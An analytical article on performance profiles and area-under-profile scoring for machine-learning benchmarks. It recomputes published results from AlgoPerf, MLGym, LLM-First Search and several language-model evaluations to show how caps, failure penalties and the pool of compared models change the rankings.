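A competition has to rank all its entrants, even if their curves cross. *AutoML Decathlon* (Roberts, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the area under the profile (AUP) for a 2022 contest between programs that build machine-learning models automatically. The final ranking used ten hidden tasks, each scored by a metric where lower was better. The organizers preferred AUP to average rank because a program in tenth place may be nearly as good as the winner if the leading results are close. MLGym, a benchmark for AI research agents, later used AUP.

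Roberts and colleagues measured the area on a logarithmic axis and ended it at *u*, the logarithm of the largest ratio in the data. Each task adds a strip of height 1/*m* that starts at the logarithm of the model's ratio and ends at *u*, so

$$\text{AUP}_A=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\bigl(u-\log_{10}r(A,t)\bigr)$$

The logarithm of a ratio is the logarithm of the model's own cost minus that of the lowest cost on the task. Collecting the terms that are the same for every model into a constant *K* gives

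$$\text{AUP}_A=K-\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log_{10}c(A,t),\qquad K=u+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log_{10}\min_B c(B,t)$$

The sum divided by *m* is the logarithm of the geometric mean of model A's raw costs. If all ratios are finite and the axis is long enough to include them, AUP therefore gives the same ranking as the geometric mean of the models' costs, which can be computed without drawing a profile. For accuracy ratios, the same is true of the geometric mean of their accuracies.

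In the five-task example, B's costs multiply to 288 and C's to 96, while their ratios multiply to 24 and 8. C is ahead by a factor of 3 either way. (A failed a task, so its geometric mean is infinite.)

The order of two models by AUP therefore does not depend on the pool, although their curves do. Adding a model can change *K*, but this raises or lowers every existing AUP by the same amount. The evaluma documentation warns against comparing AUP values from different runs for this reason, but the difference between two models' AUPs stays the same if the tasks and scores do. In its example with 19 satellite-image datasets, the best of six image models has an AUP of 0.277 and the worst has 0.206. The difference of 0.071 means that the best model's geometric mean is about 18% higher. When evaluma removed the leading model, the order of the remaining five by first-place share changed, but their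 order by AUP cannot change.

But the geometric mean doesn't limit the influence of a single task. Two Decathlon teams made no errors on HumanGait, a task that uses recordings of people walking, and the organizers replaced their losses of zero with 10⁻⁷. A team with a loss of 0.92 then had a ratio of about 9.2 million. Recalculating the geometric means from the published losses without this task reorders the top eleven teams, with second place falling to fifth and eighth rising to fourth. The winner stays first, but only by a narrow margin. Roberts and colleagues tried several remedies and found that all reasonable versions produced the same winner.

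### AlgoPerf's score is an average

The AlgoPerf benchmark caps each task's influence on the score. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues designed it to measure how quickly an algorithm can train a neural network to a target level of performance (*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, 2023). It has eight tasks, called workloads, each with its own dataset, network and target. The score is the area under the profile from τ = 1 to τ = 4 on a linear axis, divided by 3 so that an algorithm that is fastest on every workload scores 1.

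Each task again adds a strip of height 1/*m*. It starts at the algorithm's ratio and ends at 4, and a ratio above 4 adds nothing. The area is therefore

$$\text{score}_A=\frac13\int_1^4\rho_A(\tau)\,d\tau=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{4-\min\bigl(r(A,t),\,4\bigr)}{3}$$

This is an ordinary average over tasks, where a ratio of 1 gets one point, 2 gets two thirds, 3 gets one third, and 4 or more gets zero. The table applies this to the five-task cost example.

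| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.733 |

A failure scores the same as a ratio of 4, so the upper limit also sets the penalty for failing. Dolan and Moré had objected to averages with penalties because somebody has to choose the penalty, and the same objection applies here. A and B tie only because the limit is 4. A lower limit would put A ahead, and a higher one would put B ahead because A's failure would carry a larger penalty. Dahl and colleagues call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. They set one because, if a specialized algorithm is four times as fast as any general one on some problem, people with that problem will probably use the specialized one.

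The cap can also favor riskier algorithms. Suppose one algorithm has ratios of 1 and 9 on two tasks, and a second has a ratio of 5 on both. Both average 5, and a risk-averse user would choose the second because it is steadier. But AlgoPerf's formula gives the first a score of 0.5 and the second a score of 0.

### How caps and failures bring back the dependence on the pool

The geometric-mean result needs the lowest cost on each task to affect every model's AUP equally. With a cap, a lower best cost takes points from models below the cap and none from models already above it, so the terms no longer cancel. Gould and Scott's example with five problems and three solvers shows the effect:

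| Score | B with A | C with A | B without A | C without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, logarithmic axis, no cap | 0.910 | 0.720 | 0.507 | 0.317 |
| AlgoPerf's formula, cap at 4 | 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.900 | 0.556 |

Without a cap, B leads C by 0.190 in both pools. With the cap, C is slightly ahead of B, but removing A puts B far ahead. The logarithmic axis alone does not prevent this reversal, because it also occurs with a cap at 4 on that axis.

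Failures cause a similar problem. A failed task has no finite value, so the analyst has to substitute one. Giving every failure the same ratio acts like a cap and makes the ranking depend on which models are in the pool. Giving every failure a fixed raw value, such as the full time limit, makes the ranking depend on that value instead. Leaving out failed tasks would be worse, since each model's average would cover a different set of tasks.

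Dahl and colleagues use the geometric mean of raw times to measure progress from year to year, and they recommend always publishing the raw times. AlgoPerf's scores cannot measure this progress because the winner's score depends on who else competed. The *AlgoPerf* results page from MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, lists the raw times for every workload beside the scores and profiles.

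### The AlgoPerf competition

The first competition had 18 submissions from 10 teams, and *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results. In the main category, each algorithm could try five settings in parallel, such as different learning rates, and its fastest successful run counted. The organizers repeated this five times and took the median. For six of the workloads, an algorithm also had to succeed on a slightly altered version of the task, which the organizers chose after the teams had submitted their code. The table shows five of the eleven entries in this category, including the organizers' baseline. The speedups are based on geometric means of the raw times, with failures counted as the time limit.

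| Algorithm | Rank by score | Score | Speedup over the baseline | Rank by speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 1 | 0.778 | 27.9% | 1 |
| Schedule Free AdamW | 2 | 0.708 | 26.6% | 2 |
| Generalized Adam | 3 | 0.638 | 10.9% | 4 |
| Baseline | 6 | 0.571 | 0% | 9 |
| CASPR Adaptive | 8 | 0.472 | 24.3% | 3 |

Distributed Shampoo won because it succeeded on seven of the eight workloads and was close to the fastest time on most of them. It was the fastest on only two, and on the translation workload it took more than twice as long as the fastest algorithm. No algorithm succeeded on all eight. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the top entries stood out mainly for their consistency.

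The scoring rule accounts for part of this pattern. An algorithm that takes twice as long as the fastest one loses a third of the credit for that workload, and one that fails loses all of it. The teams knew this in advance and could design their algorithms accordingly. But Distributed Shampoo also had the highest geometric-mean speedup, a measure that penalizes failure far less, so consistency wasn't only a product of the rule.

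How failures were treated made a large difference for CASPR Adaptive. It received credit on only four workloads and came eighth, but it was very fast on some of them. The speedup calculation treats an algorithm that ran out of time as if it had finished just after the limit, and it leaves out failures on the altered workloads, so Kasimbeg and colleagues consider the speedups less meaningful.

Some other changes had little effect on the ranking. Most ranks stayed the same under different upper limits, and removing a single workload changed the winner in only one of eight cases. The workload removed in that case was OGBG, which involves predicting the properties of molecules.

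OGBG also shows that a ranking can depend heavily on which algorithms are in the pool. An algorithm got no credit for a workload if it took more than four times as long as the fastest algorithm on the altered version. On the altered OGBG, CASPR Adaptive needed 12% of the time limit and Schedule Free AdamW needed 61%, so Schedule Free AdamW lost its credit for the original workload too. If CASPR Adaptive, which placed eighth, is removed and the scores are recalculated from the published times, Schedule Free AdamW gets about 0.81 and would have beaten the winner, Distributed Shampoo, which gets about 0.80.

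### Resistance to training on the test tasks

A developer can also change a ranking on purpose by training a model on some of the benchmark's tasks. Gordienko and colleagues tested four ranking rules, including the mean and mean win rate. They used MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with scores for 4,507 models. Under the pairwise majority rule, a model must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks to rank first. The table gives the median number of tasks a model must be trained on to reach first place, for all models and for the quarter with the highest mean scores.

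| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 tasks), all models | MMLU, top quarter | BBH (24 tasks), all models | BBH, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |

The top quarter matters most because developers of competitive models have the most to gain. On MMLU, they would need about three times as many subjects under mean win rate as under the mean.

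Under the mean, the best strategy is to train on the tasks where the model can gain the most until it catches up with the leader. One perfect score on a weak subject can make up for small deficits on many others. Under mean win rate, the gain from a task is limited by the number of rivals the model overtakes on it. Under pairwise majority, a model that loses to a particular rival on every task has to train on more than half of the tasks to beat that rival, which is 29 on MMLU and 12 on BBH.

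Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since they found exact solutions for both suites on a laptop.

In practice, training on leaked questions may not produce the perfect scores the study assumes, and it may make the model worse on other tasks. The low numbers for the mean also partly reflect how much room the models had to improve. After an adjustment for this, mean win rate was still the most resistant rule on both suites, but its advantage over the mean on BBH was much smaller (0.92 versus 0.81).

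The study did not include performance profiles, so its numbers don't apply to them, but parts of its reasoning do. A ranking by first-place share looks easy to manipulate. Suppose the leader is best on 20 of 57 tasks and no other model is best on more than 10. A developer whose model is never best can train it on 10 of those 20 tasks, which leaves both models with 10 first places.

The calculation for the mean also applies to AUP without a cap, with logarithms in place of scores. The developer should begin with the tasks where the model's accuracy is lowest, because raising an accuracy from 0.01 to 1 multiplies the product of the model's accuracies by 100. A single very weak task can therefore matter even more than it does under the mean.

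AlgoPerf's formula limits this gain to one point per task, but a perfect score also raises the best result on the task, which lowers the rivals' scores. Suppose the best model solves 20% of a set of research problems and the developer's model learns to solve all of them. With accuracy ratios, the former leader's ratio rises from 1 to 5 and its credit falls from one point to zero. The effect is weaker on multiple-choice tasks, where guessing keeps the ratios low. It is stronger with error ratios, because a perfect score gives every model with any errors an infinite ratio. If all models are measured against a fixed reference instead, the rivals keep their points, as they do under the mean.

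## What distributions over tasks have shown about language models

The main direct use of performance profiles on language models is in *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI research agents. *MLGym* tested five then-current models on 13 tasks, such as training an image classifier or writing a strategy for a repeated game. Each task came with a baseline solution, and an agent had up to 50 steps to improve on it. All five models ran in the same agent software.

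Some tasks are scored by accuracy, 3-SAT (logic puzzles) by running time in seconds, language modeling by loss, and the games by payoffs that can be negative, so a raw average would mean little. Even on the eleven tasks where higher is better, three reinforcement learning tasks (Breakout, Mountain Car and Meta Maze) would make up more than 90% of the total for each of the three strongest models. Averaging ranks instead would count Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the worst model on the Prisoner's Dilemma, although its payoff was only 2.5% below the best.

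Nathani and colleagues computed performance ratios, drew profiles and ranked the models by AUP. They called a model infeasible on a task if it produced no valid solution or did not beat the baseline, and gave it 1.05 times the baseline's performance ratio. This mild penalty is reasonable if a user can always fall back on the baseline. But because it gives every failure a finite ratio, all the curves eventually reach 1, and their plateaus no longer show how often a model failed.

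Each model had four runs per task and could check its score on the test set any number of times during a run. The best attempt is the highest score from any check in the four runs, and the best submission is the highest score among the final solutions.

| AUP | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attempt | 1.150 | 1.142 | 1.140 | 1.015 | 1.000 |
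| Best submission | 1.176 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.039 | 1.029 |

### Recomputing MLGym's scores

Nathani and colleagues also published the raw scores, so anyone can recompute the ratios. On Mountain Car, for example, o1-preview had the best reward, 96.335, and Claude had 36.313. Claude's ratio is 96.335/36.313 = 2.65, and the base-10 logarithm of this is 0.424. On MS-COCO, an image captioning task, o1-preview scored 0.135, which is below the baseline of 0.279. The best model scored 0.298, so o1-preview's ratio under the rule for infeasible models is

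$$1.05\times\frac{0.298}{0.279}=1.12$$

The table gives all the ratios for the best attempts, with an asterisk for each infeasible result. A plain 1 marks the best model on a task, and 1.00 marks a model very slightly behind it.

| Task | o1-preview | Claude | Gemini | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 1.04 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.63 | 1.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 1.03 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
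| MS-COCO (captions) | 1.12* | 1 | 1.12* | 1.01 | 1.12* |
| MNLI (inference) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Language modeling | 1 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.24* | 1.10 |
| House prices | 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Colonel Blotto | 2.32 | 1 | 2.31 | 13.40 | 12.26 |
| Breakout | 1.12 | 1.54* | 1 | 1.21 | 1.54* |
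| Mountain Car | 1 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 2.99* | 2.99* |
| Meta Maze | 1.39 | 1 | 1.74 | 1.82 | 3.24* |
| 3-SAT | 1 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| **Mean logarithm** | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.184 | 0.198 |
| **Mean logarithm + published AUP** | 1.199 | 1.199 | 1.199 | 1.199 | 1.198 |

Without a cap, AUP equals a constant minus the mean logarithm of the ratios, so the last row should contain the same number for every model, and it does to within 0.001. The published ranking therefore orders the models by the geometric mean of their ratios. The difference of 0.008 between o1-preview and Claude means that Claude's geometric mean is about 2% larger than o1-preview's. GPT-4o's is about 41% larger than o1-preview's.

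The printed formula for AUP does not produce the published values. It puts the logarithm of the ratio on the horizontal axis and integrates from 1 to τ<sub>max</sub>, the point where every curve has reached 1:

$$\text{AUP}_A=\int_1^{\tau_{\max}}\rho_A(\tau)\,d\tau$$

On a base-10 logarithmic axis, 1 represents a ratio of 10. An integral starting at 1 would leave out almost everything in the table, and o1-preview, Claude and Gemini would tie at 0.127. The published values fit an integral from 0 to about 1.199. This upper limit doesn't match the definition of τ<sub>max</sub> either, which gives 1.127 for the best attempts and 0.780 for the best submissions.

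The rule for infeasible models is also worded ambiguously. It multiplies what it calls the baseline's score by 1.05, but the symbol stands for the baseline's ratio. If the factor applied to the raw score, a model that failed on a task where higher is better would score 5% more than the baseline. GPT-4o, with four infeasible results, would also gain about 0.01 relative to the other models, and the results would no longer match the published AUPs.

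The order of the models doesn't depend on where the axis begins and ends, as long as it covers all the ratios, but one model's AUP as a percentage of another's does. Nathani and colleagues write that Gemini achieved 99% of o1-preview's AUP at about a ninth of the cost. By the same calculation, Llama achieved 88%, although the geometric mean of its ratios was about 36% larger than o1-preview's. A longer axis would add the same amount to every AUP and bring these percentages closer to 100.

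### How firm the order is

The profiles separate the models into two groups. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 13, on which each model's best attempt was within a given tolerance.

| Tolerance | o1-preview | Claude | Gemini | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
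| 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Gemini was best on only two tasks, but it was within 10% of the best result on ten, more than any other model. Judged by first-place shares alone, it would look much weaker than o1-preview and Claude. Neither those shares nor a raw average would show how close the three models were.

Removing a single task can change the order within this group. o1-preview and Claude each lead on five tasks, and o1-preview has the higher AUP, but removing either Mountain Car or Breakout puts Claude first. Without Mountain Car, Claude's mean logarithm falls to 0.027 and o1-preview's rises to 0.053. The margin is much smaller without Breakout. Removing any other single task leaves o1-preview in the lead.

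Claude's position also depends on how the designers of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields, chose to count points. Claude's strategy had an average payoff of 0.576, compared with 0.043 for Llama's, which gives Llama a ratio of 13.4. If every payoff were higher by 1, the best strategy would be the same, but Llama's ratio would be 1.576/1.043 = 1.5. o1-preview would still be first, with a mean logarithm of 0.029, but Gemini (0.039) would overtake Claude (0.057).

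The rule for infeasible models can also determine which model ranks first. On MS-COCO, o1-preview's captions scored less than half the baseline, but the rule reduced its ratio from 2.21 to 1.12. Claude benefited less on Breakout, where its ratio fell from 2.04 to 1.54. If each valid solution kept its own score, Claude would lead with a mean logarithm of 0.067, compared with 0.072 for o1-preview. None of these changes would move Llama or GPT-4o into the top three.

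Nathani and colleagues treat the best attempt as a measure of a model's ceiling, yet o1-preview, Llama and GPT-4o have higher AUPs for their best submissions than for their best attempts, even though their raw scores did not improve. The two sets of AUPs compare models against different best scores. Claude had found its strong Blotto strategy during a run but submitted a weaker one, with a payoff of 0.228. This lowered the best submitted payoff to o1-preview's 0.247, and Llama's ratio fell from 13.4 to 6.0. Measuring how well a model kept its best solution therefore requires the raw scores, not the difference between its two AUPs.

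Taking the best of four runs also hides unreliable performance. Claude was among the top three models even though many of its runs ended in an error without any valid result. A profile of single runs would include these failures and would be more useful to someone who can run each task only once.

### LLM-First Search

*LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) used AUP to compare search methods with the same language model. In the method it proposes, the model decides at each step whether to continue the current path or try another. The alternatives included Monte Carlo tree search, in which a preset constant controls how widely the program explores. The tasks were Sudoku on two board sizes and Countdown, where the player combines three, five or seven numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of games won with GPT-4o.

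| Method | Countdown 3 | Countdown 5 | Countdown 7 | Sudoku 4×4 | Sudoku 6×6 | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-First Search | 100 | 63.16 | 47.37 | 96.84 | 2.22 | 8.99 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 100 | 60.00 | 32.63 | 100 | 0 | 7.09 |
| Best-first search | 100 | 49.47 | 11.11 | 41.05 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 82.11 | 9.47 | 0 | 53.68 | 0 | 4.06 |

The printed formula again uses the base-10 logarithm, but these ratios are far too small to give an AUP of 8.99 on a log scale. Most of the values fit an axis of plain ratios from 1 to 10, where a method earns 9 points for being best on a task and none for winning no games. Best-first search is an exception because its value on this axis should be 6.20. This version has a cap and a linear axis, like AlgoPerf's score, so it no longer ranks methods by the geometric mean.

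Nearly all of LLM-First Search's lead in AUP comes from the larger Sudoku, where it won 2.22% of games and the other methods won none. That task accounts for 1.8 points of its 1.9-point lead over Monte Carlo tree search. In the ordinary average over the five tasks, LLM-First Search leads by 3.4 percentage points, of which the larger Sudoku contributes only 0.4. The profile therefore gave great weight to a task that was almost impossible for every method. The average ranks the four methods in the same order as AUP, so little is lost by using it here.

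With o3-mini, a stronger model than GPT-4o, LLM-First Search solved 79% of the hardest Countdown games and 25% of the larger Sudokus, but its AUP fell to 7.20. Herr and colleagues skipped the easiest Countdown task for o3-mini because GPT-4o could already solve it. The reported AUPs are consistent with a calculation that still divides by five tasks and gives every method zero on the missing one. Under that calculation, 7.20 is the highest possible score, which LLM-First Search reached by being best on all four remaining tasks. These AUPs can be used to compare methods run with the same model, but not to compare GPT-4o with o3-mini.

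### ML-AutoResearch

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) later used the same scoring method to measure the effect of training. They had GPT-5 create 555 machine-learning tasks and attempt them many times. They then trained three Qwen3 models on about 17,000 of the better attempts and tested them on the MLGym tasks. The AUPs are means over three runs with different random seeds.

| Model size | Before training | After training | Reported gain |
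|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.963 | 5.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.973 | 9.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.929 | 0.984 | 5.9% |

The percentages depend on the length of the axis, as they do in MLGym. If Cai and colleagues used the same axis as Nathani and colleagues, the smallest model's gain of 0.052 would mean that the geometric mean improved by about 13%. Making the maximum ratio on the axis ten times as large would add 1 to both AUPs and reduce the reported gain from 5.7% to 2.7%, with no change in the models.

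A single AUP also hides large changes in both directions. Before training, the smallest model had no valid result in any of its three runs on Breakout, Mountain Car or Meta Maze, and afterward it had a valid result in every run. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 0.834 to 0.537. A profile that gave failed runs an infinite ratio would show the newly valid results as a higher plateau. The loss on MNLI would lower part of the curve, but a reader would need the table of raw scores to identify the task.

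Cai and colleagues don't explain some scores that need explanation. On CIFAR-10, the trained 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models each had two valid runs out of three, with a mean accuracy of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.577. If the failed run was scored as zero, both valid runs had an accuracy of 1.000, compared with Claude's best of 0.895 in MLGym. On MS-COCO, the trained 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.760, while the best of MLGym's original five models reached 0.298. Possible causes include leaked test answers and a flaw in the scoring program.

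Such results can affect the AUP considerably. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.297 on MS-COCO before training, so its improvement there corresponds to about 0.03 of AUP on MLGym's scale, more than half of its total gain. A breakthrough and a scoring error that produce the same score have the same effect on the AUP and the profile.

In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues trained the two larger models on attempts by Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights. The resulting AUPs varied widely between random seeds:

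| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before training | 1.576 | 0.633 | 0.852 | 1.020 |
| 8 billion, after training | 1.746 | 0.552 | 0.853 | 1.051 |
| 14 billion, before training | 1.713 | 0.622 | 0.912 | 1.082 |
| 14 billion, after training | 1.740 | 0.635 | 0.976 | 1.117 |

The AUPs before and after training rise and fall together from seed to seed, which suggests that much of the variation comes from differences in the best scores or axis lengths. Comparing the models within each seed is therefore safer than comparing the means. The 14-billion-parameter model improved with all three seeds. The 8-billion-parameter model improved clearly with one, got worse with another and barely changed with the third.

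The untrained 14-billion-parameter model has a mean AUP of 1.082 here and 0.929 in the main results, although both results use the same three seeds and its raw scores on the tasks it completed are nearly identical. Even within a single paper, an AUP is hard to interpret without knowing its comparison pool, axis and treatment of failures.

### How evenly a model performs within a benchmark

All the profiles so far treat a whole benchmark or game as one task, so they can't show uneven performance within it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a measure called harmony to detect this unevenness in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2 families.

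The calculation begins by grouping the items. Two items count as similar if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible words when answering them, and a clustering algorithm then finds between 2 and 20 groups. Suppose group *i* contains a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the items and the model's accuracy on it is *a<sub>i</sub>*. With *μ* for the model's overall accuracy, each group receives a weight

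$$p_i=\frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j},\qquad K_i=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

The number *b* sets how quickly the weight falls as a group's accuracy moves away from the overall accuracy. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. Harmony is the entropy of the weights, divided by its largest possible value:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i$$

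Here *k* is the number of groups. Harmony is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if one group has nearly all the weight.

If 80% of the questions in a science test are about biology, 10% about physics and 10% about geography, a model with accuracies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 on these subjects has an overall accuracy of 0.83, but the average of its three subject accuracies is only 0.67. Its harmony is 0.07. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Biology questions outweigh those on physics, chemistry, geography and environmental science, so a model that is strong mainly in biology can appear good at science in general.

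A profile that treats ARC-Easy as one task would hide this imbalance, just as the mean does. If each subject were a separate task, a model that is good only at biology would be near the best on one task out of five. The groups used for harmony would not work as tasks, because each model has its own groups and a profile requires the same tasks for every model. The tasks could instead be defined, for example, by subject labels assigned in advance.

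Harmony can also miss a large gap between subjects. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that an average is uninformative if a model gets 90% of microbiology questions right and 50% of plant biology questions. If the two subjects have equal numbers of questions, both accuracies are 0.2 away from the overall accuracy of 0.7, so the weights are equal and harmony is 1, its highest possible value. The score distribution of the two subjects would show the gap.

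The measure did well in the tests that Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed for it. They varied the share of one subject from 30% to 70%, both in a set of questions they wrote and in four MMLU subjects, and their estimates correlated strongly with the harmony of the known subject groups. These tests concerned unequal subject sizes, where the measure should work best.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how evenly models perform across groups, which can change with model size. Larger Qwen and Llama models performed less evenly than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models performed more evenly. A rise in a family's average score therefore doesn't show whether its larger models have improved on all subjects or mostly on a few.

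### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's performance can also be uneven across repeated answers to the same question and across close variants of it. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill. Every model answered each question six times.

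The strictest measure asks how likely a model is to be right in all of 16 answers, four for each question in a family. If a model answered question *j* correctly *c<sub>j</sub>* times out of six, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. It is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. One wrong answer out of 24 therefore reduces a family's score from 1 to 1/3.

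The table shows the five best of the 18 models and two weaker ones.

| Model | Correct on one try | At least 1 of 4 tries | All 4 tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
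| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try. In the last column they average 86%, with a spread of 12 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers must be correct. Refusals account for 4.4 points of that gap, because Kelly and colleagues count them as failures.

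A mean doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose one model gets exactly one answer wrong in each of 24 families, and another gets every answer wrong in one family and none in the others. Both are right 95.8% of the time, but by the strictest measure the first scores 33% and the second scores 95.8%. The second model is better for a user who can find out which questions to avoid, because the first model's mistakes are spread across every family.

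A performance profile would separate these two models if each family were a task and the score were the share of its 24 answers that are correct. If the comparison also includes a model that answers everything correctly, the first model's ratio is 24/23, or about 1.04, on every family, so its curve jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. The second model's curve stays at 0.958, because its ratio is 1 on that share of families and infinite on the rest. The second model's curve is higher only at tolerances below about 1.04, so a reader who looked only at a tolerance of 1.1 would prefer the first model.

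Most failures of the real models would also appear near the left end. For the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. A model that gets that question wrong every time still gets 18 of its 24 answers right, so its ratio is at most 1.33.

If each question counts as a task, a profile of the solve rates would show whether a model gets a question wrong every time or only sometimes. If some model in the pool is always right, each model's curve starts at the share of questions it solved in all six tries and levels off at the share it solved at least once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's curve would start at 52.6% or lower and level off at 83.6% or higher. GPT-6.2 Astra's curve would be almost flat, because the model usually gets a question right all six times or wrong all six times. On average across models, about half of the shortfall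 on the strictest measure came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it answered inconsistently.

These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier test panel had answered incorrectly. They also required at least three of four people to solve the original question in each family. The people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that remained, which is lower than the top models' accuracy on the whole benchmark. Each person answered only once, so their consistency is unknown.

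The overall score also hides differences between skills. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are nearly equal by the strictest measure, at 68.9% and 67.6%, but Hydrogen scores 93.3% on mathematics and 47.9% on vision, while Sonnet scores 85.3% and 55.7%. The benchmark has four broad categories, so a profile over them would have only four steps. Its 20 subcategories would give a finer curve, but two contain only two families each.

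## Tasks that differ in kind, difficulty and spread

Dividing each result by the best one on that task removes the units, so a single profile can combine accuracies, seconds and game payoffs. But the same ratio can represent a trivial difference on one task and a serious one on another.

Suppose the best model gets 98 of 100 questions right on an easy test and 20 right on a hard one. To be within 10% of it (τ = 1.1), a rival needs 90 right answers on the easy test and 19 on the hard one, where 18 is too few because 20 divided by 18 is 1.11. Improving from 90 to 98 on the easy test doesn't raise the rival's curve at this τ, but improving from 18 to 19 on the hard test can. Averages have the opposite problem. As Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, an average rewards progress most on the tasks where progress is easiest.

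Tasks also differ in how widely their scores spread. On multiple-choice tests, even weak models get some answers right by guessing, which keeps the accuracy ratios low, while a reward without an upper limit can produce ratios of 10 or more. The tasks with the widest spread therefore determine the right-hand part of the curve. In MLGym, three of the 13 tasks determine the curve at every tolerance above 2.

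Mixing metrics makes this worse. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares models by accuracy, time and answer length on MMLU's formal logic subject. The table shows its numbers for three models, with performance ratios in brackets.

| Metric | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 (1) | 0.49 (1.33) | 0.40 (1.63) |
| Time in seconds | 0.49 (1.53) | 0.32 (1) | 0.41 (1.28) |
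| Answer length in bytes | 1.17 (1.17) | 2.00 (2) | 1.00 (1) |

A majority vote among the metrics gives a cycle, in which GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three accuracy and efficiency metrics produced such a cycle. A profile over the three metrics has no cycle here. GPT-4's curve is never below the other two, and Qwen1.5's is the last to reach 1 because its answers average two bytes instead of one, a difference no user would notice. The profile gives a clear order only because it treats a doubling in length as equal to a halving in accuracy.

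An analyst could even out the spreads by dividing the logarithm of each ratio by the standard deviation of that logarithm across models on the task. This would stop a few tasks from dominating the right-hand part of the curve, but it would also enlarge negligible differences on tasks where all the models have similar scores. The standard deviation would also change whenever a model was added.

### The mix of tasks sets the weights

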